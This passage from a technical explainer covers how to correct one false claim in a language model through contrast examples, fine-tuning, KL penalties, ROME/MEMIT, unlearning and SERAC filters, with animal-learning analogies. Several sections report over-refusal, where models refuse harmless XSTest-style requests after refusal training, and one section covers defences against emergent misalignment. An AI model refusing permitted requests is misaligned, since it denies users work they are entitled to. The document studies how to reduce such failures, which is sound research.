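López-Ávila and colleagues also varied who wrote the answers in their general contrast examples. The model refused 15.2% of the XSTest prompts when the answers came from an outside source, and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B itself had answered nearly the same questions. A second comparison gave 25.2% and 4.4%. Part of the difference may be due to filtering, since a second model had checked Qwen3-8B's answers for refusals but the outside answers weren't checked. Another likely reason is that a model's own answers are already probable under that model, so training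 on them changes little else.

### Contrasts that the model doesn't learn

The four-feature table shows only where training ends. A very near contrast can take a long time to get there. Suppose the exact proposition barely registers in the model, so that X has size 0.1 in the target question and the other features have size 1. The target question's overlap with itself is then 3 + 0.1² = 3.01, and its overlap with the near contrast is 3. Let *R*_T be the refusal strength for the target question, which should reach 1, and *R*_N the strength for the near contrast, which should stay at 0. One pass over both examples changes them by

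$$\Delta R_T=\alpha\,[\,3.01(1-R_T)-3R_N\,]$$

$$\Delta R_N=\alpha\,[\,3(1-R_T)-3R_N\,]$$

Adding and subtracting these gives the change in what the pair shares and the change in the difference between them:

$$\Delta(R_T+R_N)\approx 6\alpha\,[\,1-(R_T+R_N)\,]$$

$$\Delta(R_T-R_N)=0.01\alpha\,(1-R_T)$$

The sum approaches 1 at a rate of 6α. Once the sum reaches 1, 1 − *R*_T equals half the gap between the difference and 1, so the difference approaches 1 at a rate of only 0.005α, which is 1,200 times slower. With α = 0.1, the model learns within a few passes to refuse both questions with a strength of about 1/2, but it then needs about 1,400 more passes to halve the remaining gap. If X had size 1 like the other features, the difference would be learned only about 14 times more slowly than the sum.

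This may explain why the mice could barely tell a 9.5-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. It may also explain why "I don't know" and an ordinary answer conflict when the model represents two questions in nearly the same way. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) reports something similar for unlearning in Llama 2, where the task's estimated difficulty was about 50% higher when the material to forget and the material to keep were similar in meaning.

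Lu and colleagues found a case where near contrasts had little effect. As ordinary refusal training made models refuse more harmful requests, it also made them refuse more requests that only looked harmful. Adding 250 harmless but alarming prompts from XSTest to the training data hardly changed this. The models still refused 16% to 26% of those same prompts after training on them.

Their remedy was to separate the two kinds of request before teaching any refusals. The first stage adjusts the activations in a middle layer while the layers above stay fixed. It pulls the activations for harmful requests together, does the same for harmless but alarming ones, and pushes the two groups apart, pushing hardest on the pairs that are most difficult to separate. Ordinary refusal training follows. In the four-feature model, the first stage would amount to making X larger.

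| Harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: refusal training only | 73% | 66% | 79% |
| XSTest: contrasts mixed in | 75% | 74% | 84% |
| XSTest: groups separated first | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Four other test sets: refusal training only | 77.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Four other test sets: contrasts mixed in | 77.5% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Four other test sets: groups separated first | 88.3% | 88.0% | 91.5% |

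The XSTest rows exaggerate the benefit because Lu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 250 prompts, as they acknowledge. The lower rows, which are simple averages over four benchmarks, are a fairer test. In those rows, the separation stage gained roughly 10 to 16 points over refusal training alone, with little or no loss of safety. But Llama lost five or six points on two general question-answering tests, which would be a problem for a correction that is supposed to leave other answers unchanged.

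Mixing in near contrasts worked for Xue and colleagues and for López-Ávila and colleagues, and it isn't clear why it failed here. One reason may be that the 250 XSTest prompts were only about 1% of the training examples, while matched contrasts made up a much larger share in the other two studies. The XSTest prompts were also not written as partners for the harmful requests in the training data. If the small share was the problem, a developer should first try giving near contrasts more weight, and consider a separate stage only if that doesn't work. That stage used hundreds of prompts on each side, and a single claim about a mayor may not supply that many distinct ones.

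### Neighboring facts in unlearning

Unlearning researchers also choose contrast examples, which they usually call the "retain set". Several recent methods favor facts close to the ones the model should forget.

Peleg and colleagues compared two training sets for making Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster. The simpler set had direct questions about the disaster and contrasts on related subjects. The fuller one added contrasts of several other kinds:

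- other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight
- questions of the same form about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters
- questions that reuse a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep
- general knowledge

With the fuller set, five of the six methods retained more of what they were meant to keep. GradDiff, the weakest, rose from 23.8% to 45.2% correct, compared with 51.1% for the original model. Only NPO slipped, from 40.8% to 39.8%. The fuller set also had more varied questions about the disaster itself, so the contrasts may not account for all of the improvement.

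One failure resembles the third row of the four-feature table. In the simpler set, the contrast examples covered related subjects, and the word "Challenger" appeared only in questions the model was learning not to answer. These contrasts did not protect the word itself. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the models trained with five of the six methods gave wrong or garbled answers.

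Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, used neighbors more directly. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples. For each fact to forget, their method, NEDS, finds 10 nearby facts with similar meanings and trains the model to keep answering questions about them correctly. It suppresses the target fact the same way NPO does, so NPO is roughly NEDS without the neighbors.

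| | Target fact forgotten | Locality score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before | 0.253 | 0.653 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3-8B before | 0.074 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.698 |

Neighboring facts seem to help Mistral and hurt Llama. But NPO made Llama forget much less, so there was less damage for them to prevent. The locality score also depends on an answer key, so it doesn't measure only what the model retained. NPO raised Llama's score from 0.728 to 0.938, though a model can't retain more than it had. On this evidence, neighboring facts are a reasonable choice of contrast examples, but they don't reliably prevent damage.

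A cleaner comparison comes from Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*. They found that unlearning did the most damage to kept facts whose internal representations were closest to the forgotten ones. They therefore kept the same pool of contrasts and drew the close ones more often. If a contrast has rank *r* by closeness, and *m* is the number of contrasts that count as close, its weight in the draw is

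$$w=1+\beta\,\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{r}{m}\right)$$

With β = 1, for example, the nearest contrast comes up almost twice as often as a distant one. This **adaptive neighborhood sampling** raised the score on neighboring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, and forgetting hardly changed. The original model scored 87.6, so the sampling recovered about a quarter of the drop. It also adds little computation, because the ranking of the contrasts barely changed during training and a developer would need to calculate it only once.

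In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) select neighboring facts by embedding similarity, scoring each by its closest match in the set to be forgotten. Their method corrects the model's output as it answers, without retraining the model. They report that it matched or beat methods that used the full retain set, with a ninth as many examples.

The amount of generic material seems to matter much less. *RA²* (2026) cut the unrelated text used during unlearning from 500 passages to 25, repeating them to keep the total number of examples the same. The model scored 56.6% on MMLU, the broad exam, with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25. It scored 52.9% with 250, so the differences look like noise. A few dozen generic contrasts may be enough, but some are still worth including because unrelated text reduced the constant shift that narrow training leaves in a model's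 activations.

### A contrast set for Anna Reyes

None of these studies corrected one false claim about one person, so the numbers below are a starting guess. Suppose the replacement answer is "Anna Reyes reported the bribery. Two managers went to jail for it." The developer writes 60 in-scope examples and 120 contrast examples. The in-scope examples include paraphrases of the target question and questions about what the answer implies, such as "Does Reyes have a criminal record?"

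| Group | Contrast example and its answer | Number | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different proposition | Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme? Yes. | 30 | Whose report exposed the managers' bribery? |
| Other facts about Reyes | What office does Anna Reyes hold? She is a mayor. | 25 | Where was Anna Reyes born? |
| Same accusation, guilty person | Did Victor Hale go to jail for bribery? Yes. | 20 | Did the other manager go to jail? |
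| Same accusation, innocent person | Did Lena Ortiz go to jail for bribery? No. | 10 | What is Lena Ortiz known for? |
| The false rumour | Translate "Anna Reyes went to jail for bribery" into Spanish. (The translation) | 10 | What does this blog post accuse Reyes of? |
| Unrelated | What is the boiling point of water? 100°C at sea level. | 25 | A sample of general knowledge questions |

The first group changes what Reyes did, and the groups about Hale and Ortiz change who did it. The rumour group keeps the person and the act the same but changes what the user wants the model to do with the claim. Leaving out any of these groups could move the fault instead of removing it. In the four-feature model, contrasts about Reyes alone moved it to Hale. The 30 examples with the same words should cover about ten different facts in three wordings each, if the case has that many.

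The right set of contrast examples also depends on the replacement answer. If that answer were just "No", the question about Ortiz, which is also answered "No", would strengthen the link between bribery and "No". The developer should then replace the Ortiz question with questions about additional people who are guilty of bribery.

The contrasts also need to match the in-scope examples in question format. If every in-scope example asks for a yes or no and most of the contrasts don't, the model can learn to give the replacement answer to yes-or-no questions in general. Peleg and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each question with a contrast in the same format, such as one fill-in-the-blank question with another.

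The developer can collect answers by asking the model each contrast question before the correction training and keeping the answers that are true. This follows López-Ávila and colleagues' result with Qwen3-8B's own answers. If the model gets Reyes's birthplace wrong, it is simplest to leave that question out, because fixing the answer would add a second correction whose effects would also spread.

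#### The order of training

Terrace's results support including contrasts in every batch from the first. Lawrence's method starts with easy pairs, so the early batches could contain more questions about Hale and Reyes's office, and the later ones more questions that use the same words as the target. This ordering is easy to try, but none of the studies above tested it on a language model.

If checks during training show that the model still gets some near contrasts wrong, a sensible first step is to sample those examples more often, as in adaptive neighborhood sampling. The second is to add versions that differ more plainly from the target question, such as "Who did Anna Reyes tell about the bribery scheme?" A separate stage like Lu and colleagues' would be a last resort.

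#### What to keep out of training

The test questions should concern facts that the training data don't mention, not just reword the training questions. Ideally, they should also include one whole kind of question that was left out of training. Peleg and colleagues held out their five most distant groups of subjects and every indirect question about the disaster. Dahal and colleagues trained only on direct questions and tested on paraphrases, reversed questions and chains of reasoning. For Reyes, the developer could use only translation requests as rumour examples in training, then test with requests for summaries and draft replies.

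The test questions also need a different writer from the training questions. Peleg and colleagues used one language model to reword the training questions and another to reword the test questions, so that a model couldn't score well by learning one writer's style. Every test of the contrasts needs a matching test on new paraphrases of the target question. Both Xue and colleagues and López-Ávila and colleagues lost some wanted refusals when they added near contrasts, and a developer who tested only the out-of-scope questions would miss the same loss here.

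## Choosing how to change the model

The contrast set specifies which answers to keep, but methods use it differently, and some don't use it at all.

| Method | What it changes | What keeps the change narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with added data | Many parameters, or a small added set | The contrast examples |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | The same | A cost for moving away from the original model |
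| Locate-and-edit (ROME, MEMIT) | One matrix in one or a few layers | A calculation that ties the change to the subject's name |
| Unlearning | Many parameters | Examples of what to keep |
| External filter or scope classifier | Nothing in the model | How well the classifier recognizes in-scope questions |

### Fine-tuning with added data

Researchers in knowledge editing long treated plain fine-tuning as a weak baseline. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on one CounterFact edit at a time always produced the new answer, but locality fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Locality is the share of questions about other subjects on which the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the edit's new one.

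Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, made standard fine-tuning competitive by training only on the words of the answer, not the question, and by adding about 15 paraphrases and 20 random unrelated facts for each edit. The paraphrases were crude and consisted of the original sentence with some machine-generated words in front. The table shows the results of making 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at once.

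| Training | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
| Answer words only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| With paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| With paraphrases and random facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| MEMIT, a specialized editor | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

The paraphrases raised generality by 30 points, and the random facts raised locality by 34. The random facts came from the same dataset as the edits and had the same sentence forms, so they resembled the test questions more than a question about boiling water resembles one about Reyes. Updating only three of the model's layers raised locality further, to 80.2%.

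For single edits, Gangadhar and Stratos found that similar facts helped more than random ones. With the 15 nearest facts as contrast examples, GPT-2 XL's locality was 69.0%, compared with 75.4% for ROME. They suggest that the choice of examples matters more when there are few of them, as with one claim about Reyes.

These scores only compare the probabilities of short answers, so they can miss damage to longer text. Gangadhar and Stratos also used a fluency score that drops when text becomes repetitive. It fell from 622 to 352. Training on some Wikipedia text at the same time brought it back to 609 but slightly reduced editing performance.

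In *Better Call SAUL*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2024) repeated the method with all layers trainable and got a fluency score of only 209. Asked to continue a sentence about a railway line's surroundings, the edited model wrote "Melbourne Melbourne Melbourne". They attribute this to training that concentrates on a few answer words. The artificial paraphrases did the most harm, since fluency was 191 with paraphrases alone and 379 with random facts alone. When they dropped the paraphrases, followed each edited sentence with a random fact and trained on both, fluency rose to 601 and the editing score improved slightly. On zsRE, however, the original method hardly affected fluency, so the damage depends on the data.

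A correction about Reyes that uses natural paraphrases and full-sentence answers should avoid the worst of this. It is still worth asking the corrected model for a few paragraphs about her, because short test questions wouldn't reveal the problem. Fine-tuning with added data is the first choice for a developer who has a good contrast set, and often the only choice for one who must train the model through a company's API.

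### Adding a penalty on change

A developer can also limit the change directly, for example by capping how far any parameter may move. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, a cap raised locality from 40.4% to 70.3% but lowered generality from 87.9% to 48.7%. With the cap, the model learned the training sentence but often not its paraphrases.

Another way is to penalize changes in the model's output. The usual measure of change is the **KL divergence**, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compared this penalty with several other defences, including mixing ordinary questions and answers into the training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty and the mixing each removed roughly 90% of the emergent misalignment.

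The researchers also checked whether each defence let the model learn harmless tasks. One task swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so the correct answers contradicted what the model had learned before. In another, the model answered questions in Faroese, which it had probably seen little of.

| Training | Ordinary arithmetic | Swapped symbols (three versions) | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
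| None | 41% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 37% | 30–38% | 42% |
| With a KL penalty | 48% | 0–1% | 45% |
| With 5% other data mixed in | 36% | 29–38% | 41% |

The penalty completely blocked the swapped symbols but not the Faroese, while mixing in other data blocked neither. In a small reinforcement learning test on school maths, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and mixing did not reduce it. Most of these figures come from single runs, all on Qwen models, but the gap on the swapped symbols is too large to be noise.

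Correcting the claim about Reyes is more like swapping the symbols than learning Faroese, because the model already gives a definite answer and has to give the opposite one. Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training examples themselves, where it resists the very change the developer wants. For a one-token answer, suppose the original model gives the new answer with probability *p*₀, and training minimizes −log *p* plus λ times the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original. With the original distribution as the reference for the average, the best the model can do is

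$$p=\frac{1+\lambda p_0}{1+\lambda}$$

If *p*₀ is close to zero, more training can't raise "No" above 91% when λ is 0.1, the setting in these experiments, or above 50% when λ is 1. This limit is too mild to fully explain the score of zero on the swapped symbols.

A sensible alternative is to apply the penalty only to the contrast examples. The developer wants to keep the model's original answers to those examples, so the penalty doesn't work against any wanted change.

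Mixing in larger amounts of random data made the model's answers less coherent. Choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned especially low probability worked better, but many of the top choices were refusals, which also led to incoherent answers, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. The contrast set for Reyes needs the same check, since a refusal among the ordinary answers would teach the model to refuse, which the set is meant to prevent.

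### Protecting the other possible answers

*KLOD* avoids the conflict differently. It raises the probability of each token in the new answer only until that probability reaches 85%, and it keeps the probabilities of all other tokens at that position in their original proportions. It also penalizes any change in the model's predictions earlier in the sentence.

The table compares KLOD with fine-tuning of the same layer using the usual training objective, after 3,000 edits. Efficacy was above 99% throughout.

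| Model and dataset | Generality: usual / KLOD | Locality: usual / KLOD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 55.8 / 47.4% | 1.9 / 44.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 89.2 / 86.9% | 51.2 / 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 55.2 / 68.1% | 8.1 / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 88.6 / 87.9% | 68.7 / 78.5% |

On Llama and CounterFact, stopping training when the new answer reached 85% raised locality only from 1.9% to 2.0% without the other two parts. With them, locality fell from 44.8% to 19.5% when training continued until the new answer was close to 100%. That fits the simplified log-odds model, in which stopping at 85% instead of 99% would cut refusals of the question about Reyes's office from 50% to 19%.

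KLOD has a drawback for correcting false claims because the old answer is among the alternatives it protects. Suppose the model originally answers "Yes" 90% of the time, "No" 5% and something else 5%. If training raises "No" to exactly 85% and keeps the other answers in proportion, "Yes" still gets 0.15 × 90/95, or about 14%. A chatbot that samples its answers would repeat the false claim to about one user in seven. A developer could raise the threshold to 99%, cutting "Yes" to about 1%, or leave "Yes" out of the protected alternatives.

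A penalty is most useful when the contrast examples can't cover everything that might go wrong, or when many corrections accumulate. KLOD's large gains came after thousands of edits, so a penalty would probably help less with a single correction.

### ROME, step by step

Locate-and-edit methods calculate a change to particular parameters instead of training on examples. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) starts by finding where the model retrieves a fact.

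The ROME paper tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, using three kinds of run. The first recorded the model's activations on a normal prompt. The second added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The third kept the noise but restored one activation at a time. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Much of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

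ROME treats a matrix *W* in one of these blocks as a lookup table. The input is a **key**, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the output is a **value**, which carries what the model knows about it. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key *k*\*. ROME puts short random texts in front of the name "Anna Reyes" and averages the matrix's inputs at the last token of the name.
2. Find a new value *v*\*. ROME searches for an output that makes the model give the new answer. The search also tries to preserve how the model continues "Anna Reyes is a".
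3. Change *W* so that *k*\* produces *v*\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The change in the output for any other key *k* is

$$\Delta W\,k=(v^*-Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

*C* describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. The first factor is the error, the gap between the wanted output and the current one. The fraction measures similarity to Reyes's key and equals 1 for that key itself. ROME's edits therefore spread by the same rule as learning in the Rescorla-Wagner and neural network equations, except that the similarity is between subjects rather than whole questions.

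That should protect Victor Hale, whose name has a different key, but it does little to protect other facts about Reyes. GPT models process text from left to right, so when the model reaches the end of her name in "Did Anna Reyes go to jail for bribery?", it hasn't yet processed "jail". The key would be much the same if the question were "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?" Only later layers can distinguish the two questions. This probably helps explain why ROME did so badly on other facts about the same subject in RippleEdits.

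On GPT-2 XL, ROME had an efficacy of 100%, a generality of 96.4% and a locality of 75.4%, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Fifteen volunteers found its text more consistent with the new fact than text from a model fine-tuned with a cap, but somewhat less fluent. ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit to what follows "Anna Reyes", the model might still name her when a user asks who went to jail for the bribery, so that question would need its own edit.

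### MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, first finds an internal state for each subject that would produce the new answer. It then edits several layers in order, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Each layer supplies an equal share of the remaining change, and MEMIT recalculates the activations before editing the next.

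*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main mathematical difference from ROME. ROME requires the new key to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise between new and old associations. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula closes only part of the gap in each layer's output:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad s=k^{*\top}C_0^{-1}k^*$$

*C*₀ is ROME's *C* multiplied by a number the developer chooses. A larger number gives more weight to old associations, which makes *s* smaller and the edit weaker. Meng and colleagues found that, with few edits, ROME carried over better to paraphrases but had slightly lower locality.

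MEMIT handled 10,000 edits to GPT-J well, but after the same edits ROME scored only about 50% on both efficacy and locality, no better than guessing between two answers. MEMIT made those edits in one batch. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made edits one after another, MEMIT's locality declined steadily, although ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT did.

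These methods suit a developer who has the model's parameters but few training examples and wants to replace one short fact with another. A company that receives a complaint every week would need to collect the complaints into batches or use another method.

### Planning for the neighboring facts

Huang and colleagues developed Joint Neighborhood Optimization, or JNO, after measuring how often edits damage related facts. Before changing any parameters, JNO lists the facts that should change with the edit and those that should stay, then computes all the new values together. A "pressure-aware" objective keeps the new values close when their keys are close, and it penalizes large changes more heavily when their keys resemble those of facts that should stay. JNO cancels the edit if the new values wouldn't produce the intended answers.

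Huang and colleagues also derived a limit that applies to any such method. Suppose the edit must leave the output for a kept fact exactly as it was, and let *d* be the cosine similarity between the two keys. The largest possible change is then

$$\lVert r\rVert\le B\,\lVert k\rVert\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

where ‖*k*‖ is the length of the edited fact's key and *B* limits the size of the change to the matrix. At *d* = 0.99, only 14% of the room for change remains, and at *d* = 1 there is none. If two questions about Reyes produce the same key, no edit to that matrix can change its output for one and not the other.

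The results below are for 839 RippleEdits edits to LLaMA3. Every method received the same lists of neighboring facts.

| Method | Edit succeeds | Logical consequences | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| JNO without the extra penalty near kept facts | 94.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| JNO without cancellations | 98.9% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

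The penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement on other facts about the subject. The few canceled edits don't explain JNO's advantage, because JNO still beat AlphaEdit when it carried out every request. But even with JNO, the model got more than a quarter of the subject's other facts wrong. That seems too many for a correction that must not change what the model says about Reyes's career.

### Unlearning

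Unlearning tends to damage other answers. Every method in Ye and colleagues' comparison lowered accuracy on what the model was meant to keep.

Unlearning and editing overlap. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated unlearning as an edit that replaces a fact with a refusal. They found that two editing methods, WISE and AlphaEdit, competed strongly with unlearning methods, especially for knowledge from a model's original training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies such edits as suppressing behavior, which is weaker than removing the information.

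That difference matters for private or dangerous information that someone might try to recover. It matters less for Reyes because the false claim isn't a secret. Suppressing the claim also doesn't determine what the model will say instead, so unlearning alone is a poor fit when the developer has a true answer to teach.

### SERAC and other filters

A filter leaves the model unchanged. The block on Brian Hood's name was probably a crude filter, and Mitchell and colleagues' SERAC is a more selective one. SERAC combines a memory that stores the corrections, a **scope classifier** that detects questions they apply to, and a small second model that answers those questions.

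The classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of each stored correction. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the second model receives the question and the corresponding correction and writes the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers as before. Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on corrections paired with questions. Each pair was labeled as in or out of scope, much like the examples in Reyes's contrast set.

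On a hard question-answering test with 10 edits, SERAC gave 91.3% of the required new answers and changed 2.8% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on the edits alone gave 32.1% of the new answers and changed 10.9% of the others. SERAC's errors came mostly from its classifier, which correctly identified 85.5% of the hard in-scope questions and 96.7% of the hard out-of-scope ones. On a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly identified only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims. A slower classifier that reads the question and the correction together did better on both tests.

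If the classifier sends a question to the second model by mistake, the answer may well be wrong, because that model knows much less than the original. On hard out-of-scope questions it was right only 4.2% of the time. A developer could instead put the stored correction into the original model's prompt. When Mitchell and colleagues tried this, it succeeded only 27.8% of the time, but their model was a 2020-era question answerer. Current chatbots are much better at following instructions, so the approach is worth testing again.

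A filter is easy to add and remove and takes little extra time, and corrections don't disturb one another's parameters. It suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and needs a quick fix. But it protects only the products that use it. Hood's name, for example, caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface, and anyone who downloads a model's parameters gets the model without the filter.

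### What editing benchmarks can say about refusals

Most of the results for ROME, MEMIT, KLOD and fine-tuning come from benchmarks that replace one object with another, such as one city with a different city. These results are reasonable but imperfect evidence about corrections that state a true fact. The new answer in CounterFact is always false, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes, whereas a model may already have learned part of the truth about Reyes.

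Locality results on CounterFact are much weaker evidence about refusals. A refusal fits almost any question, unlike the name of a city, so it can spread more widely. Replacing Paris with Rome also should not strengthen the internal mechanisms that many kinds of refusal share. A method could have excellent locality on CounterFact and still make a model refuse safe requests.

ROME may be a particularly bad choice for teaching a refusal because it would attach "I can't discuss that" to the representation of Reyes's name, which is present in every question that mentions her. Li and colleagues' results show that editors can produce refusals, but limiting those refusals to the target question is harder.

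Some lessons probably carry over to refusals. Training on paraphrases should help the model refuse reworded versions of the target question, and training on unedited facts should help preserve its other answers, because both effects depend on which answers training rewards. The percentages are unlikely to carry over. A direct test would be to replace the new object in existing CounterFact edits with a refusal, then count how often the model refuses other questions about the same subjects and XSTest's safe requests.

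### A method for Anna Reyes

Fine-tuning on the full contrast set seems the best starting point for getting the true-fact answer about Reyes. It is the only one of these methods that can train the model directly on questions that contain her name but have different right answers. If the developer controls the training code, it makes sense to update only a few middle layers and add a KL penalty on the contrast examples, but not on the target question, so that its answer can change. A scope classifier could handle questions about the accusation during training. The developer should switch it off before testing the new model, because it could hide a failed correction.

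## Reading the errors that remain and repairing them

Even with a good contrast set, the corrected model will probably get some held-out questions about Reyes wrong. The pattern of errors across the question groups often suggests what to change. The table below shows the percentage of answers in each group that contain the replacement answer, which is "No" in the row on denial and a refusal in all the others. The figures are invented and exaggerated to make each pattern easy to see. The harsher questions, such as "Is Victor Hale a criminal who went to prison for bribery?", have more to do with crime than the target question does.

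| Pattern | Target question | Paraphrases | Other facts about Reyes | Hale and jail | Harsher questions about Hale | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal everywhere | 98 | 97 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 91 |
| Refusal that follows her name | 98 | 90 | 88 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Refusal that follows "bribery" | 98 | 71 | 3 | 86 | 87 | 1 |
| Strongest refusal beyond the target | 84 | 82 | 5 | 70 | 96 | 1 |
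| Denial that spread | 98 | 97 | 7 | 81 | 83 | 0 |
| Paraphrases missed | 98 | 41 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each pattern has a likely cause, an example that should help and a test that could show the diagnosis to be wrong.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Example to add next | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal everywhere | The contrast examples are having no effect | What is the boiling point of water? 100°C at sea level. | The model also refuses the contrast examples it trained on |
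| Refusal that follows her name | Her name alone predicts the refusal | What office does Anna Reyes hold? She is a mayor. | The model refuses to alphabetize a list of names that includes hers |
| Refusal that follows "bribery" | The word alone predicts the refusal | What does "bribery" mean? (A definition) | Refusals drop when the question says Hale "paid off officials" |
| Strongest refusal beyond the target | Possibly peak shift, with all the near contrasts on one side | Is Victor Hale a criminal who went to prison for bribery? Yes. | In a copy trained without the contrasts about reporting, the peak returns to the target |
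| Denial that spread | "No" has become the answer to any accusation | Did Victor Hale go to jail for bribery? Yes. | Asked what happened to Hale after the trial, the model still says he went to jail |
| Paraphrases missed | Too few wordings in training | Was Mayor Reyes ever behind bars over the payments? (The replacement answer) Also the same question about Hale: Yes. | The model also misses new paraphrases that don't resemble any contrast example |

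If the model refuses everything except the exact contrast examples it trained on, it has memorized them, and more varied examples would help more than extra repetitions of the same ones.

A peak shift is easy to misread. The original model may already refuse harsher questions more often, so the developer should compare the increases in refusal rather than the final rates. If the model refuses nearly every question in both groups, the developer can't tell from the rates which response is stronger, and the log-odds of a refusal are a better measure.

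When the denial has spread, the open question about Hale tests whether the model can still recall what happened to him. If it now answers that he stayed free, the training has damaged the stored fact itself, and the developer should add full-sentence answers about his conviction as well as another "Yes".

When the model misses paraphrases, the contrast examples may be the cause. If most of the missed wordings resemble the contrast question "Did Anna Reyes report a bribery scheme?", the model has probably extended that question's "Yes" to them. Those wordings need to go into the training set with the replacement answer.

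After adding examples, the developer can continue training the faulty model or start again from the original. Starting again seems safer, because further training might only suppress the unwanted refusals, and a suppressed response can return. The false claim could return for the same reason.

### Why an old response can come back

**Extinction** is the decline of a learned response when reinforcement stops. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a dog that salivated at a buzzer, a metronome and a touch on the skin, because each had signaled acid in its mouth. A colleague, Babkin, repeated the metronome without the acid until the dog stopped responding to it. The dog also stopped responding to the touch, which had produced the weakest response of the three, and responded less to the buzzer, which had produced the strongest. The suppression had spread to other signals, as it did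 at first in Honig and Slivka's pigeons.

**Spontaneous recovery** is the return of an extinguished response after a rest. During a lecture, Pavlov repeatedly sounded a metronome without feeding a dog that had learned to expect food. The last time, the dog produced 3 drops of saliva after 13 seconds. Twenty-three minutes later, still without having been fed, it produced 6 drops after 5 seconds.

Pavlov also found that extinction could keep deepening after the response had reached zero. Deeper extinction took longer to wear off, but it also weakened other reflexes more. Similarly, continuing corrective training after the false claim disappears could make the correction last longer but also affect more of the model's other claims.

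Results are mixed on whether fear returns in people after extinction. One study in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* found much more fear a week after extinction than on the same day, while other research found no significant return after 48 hours. In the first study, counterconditioning, which pairs the feared stimulus with something pleasant, didn't reduce the recovery. This is a reason not to assume that teaching a model a replacement answer prevents relapse.

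**Renewal** is the return of an extinguished response in a different setting. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, trained 32 rats to press a lever for food in one box. Half of them then underwent extinction in a second box with a different smell and floor. Back in the first box, these rats pressed more than ten times as often as in the second, although the lever still produced nothing. The other rats underwent training and extinction in the same box. They pressed 67% more when they moved to a box where they had never had a lever. In another experiment, tripling the number of extinction sessions reduced pressing overall but did not measurably weaken renewal.

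Renewal can be brief. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues gave rats shocks after a tone in one box, then extinguished their fear of it in another. On the first test tone, 30 of 32 rats froze more in the original box, but by the fourth tone the difference between the boxes was no longer significant, so an average over many trials would have understated the relapse.

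The generalization gradient can return along with the response. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave six rats five levers and rewarded presses only on the middle one. When the rats returned to the original box after extinction elsewhere, they pressed at no more than a quarter of their old rate, but their presses were spread across the levers more as they had been in training than at the end of extinction. If the claim about Reyes returned, related errors, such as counting three people in jail instead of two, might return with it.

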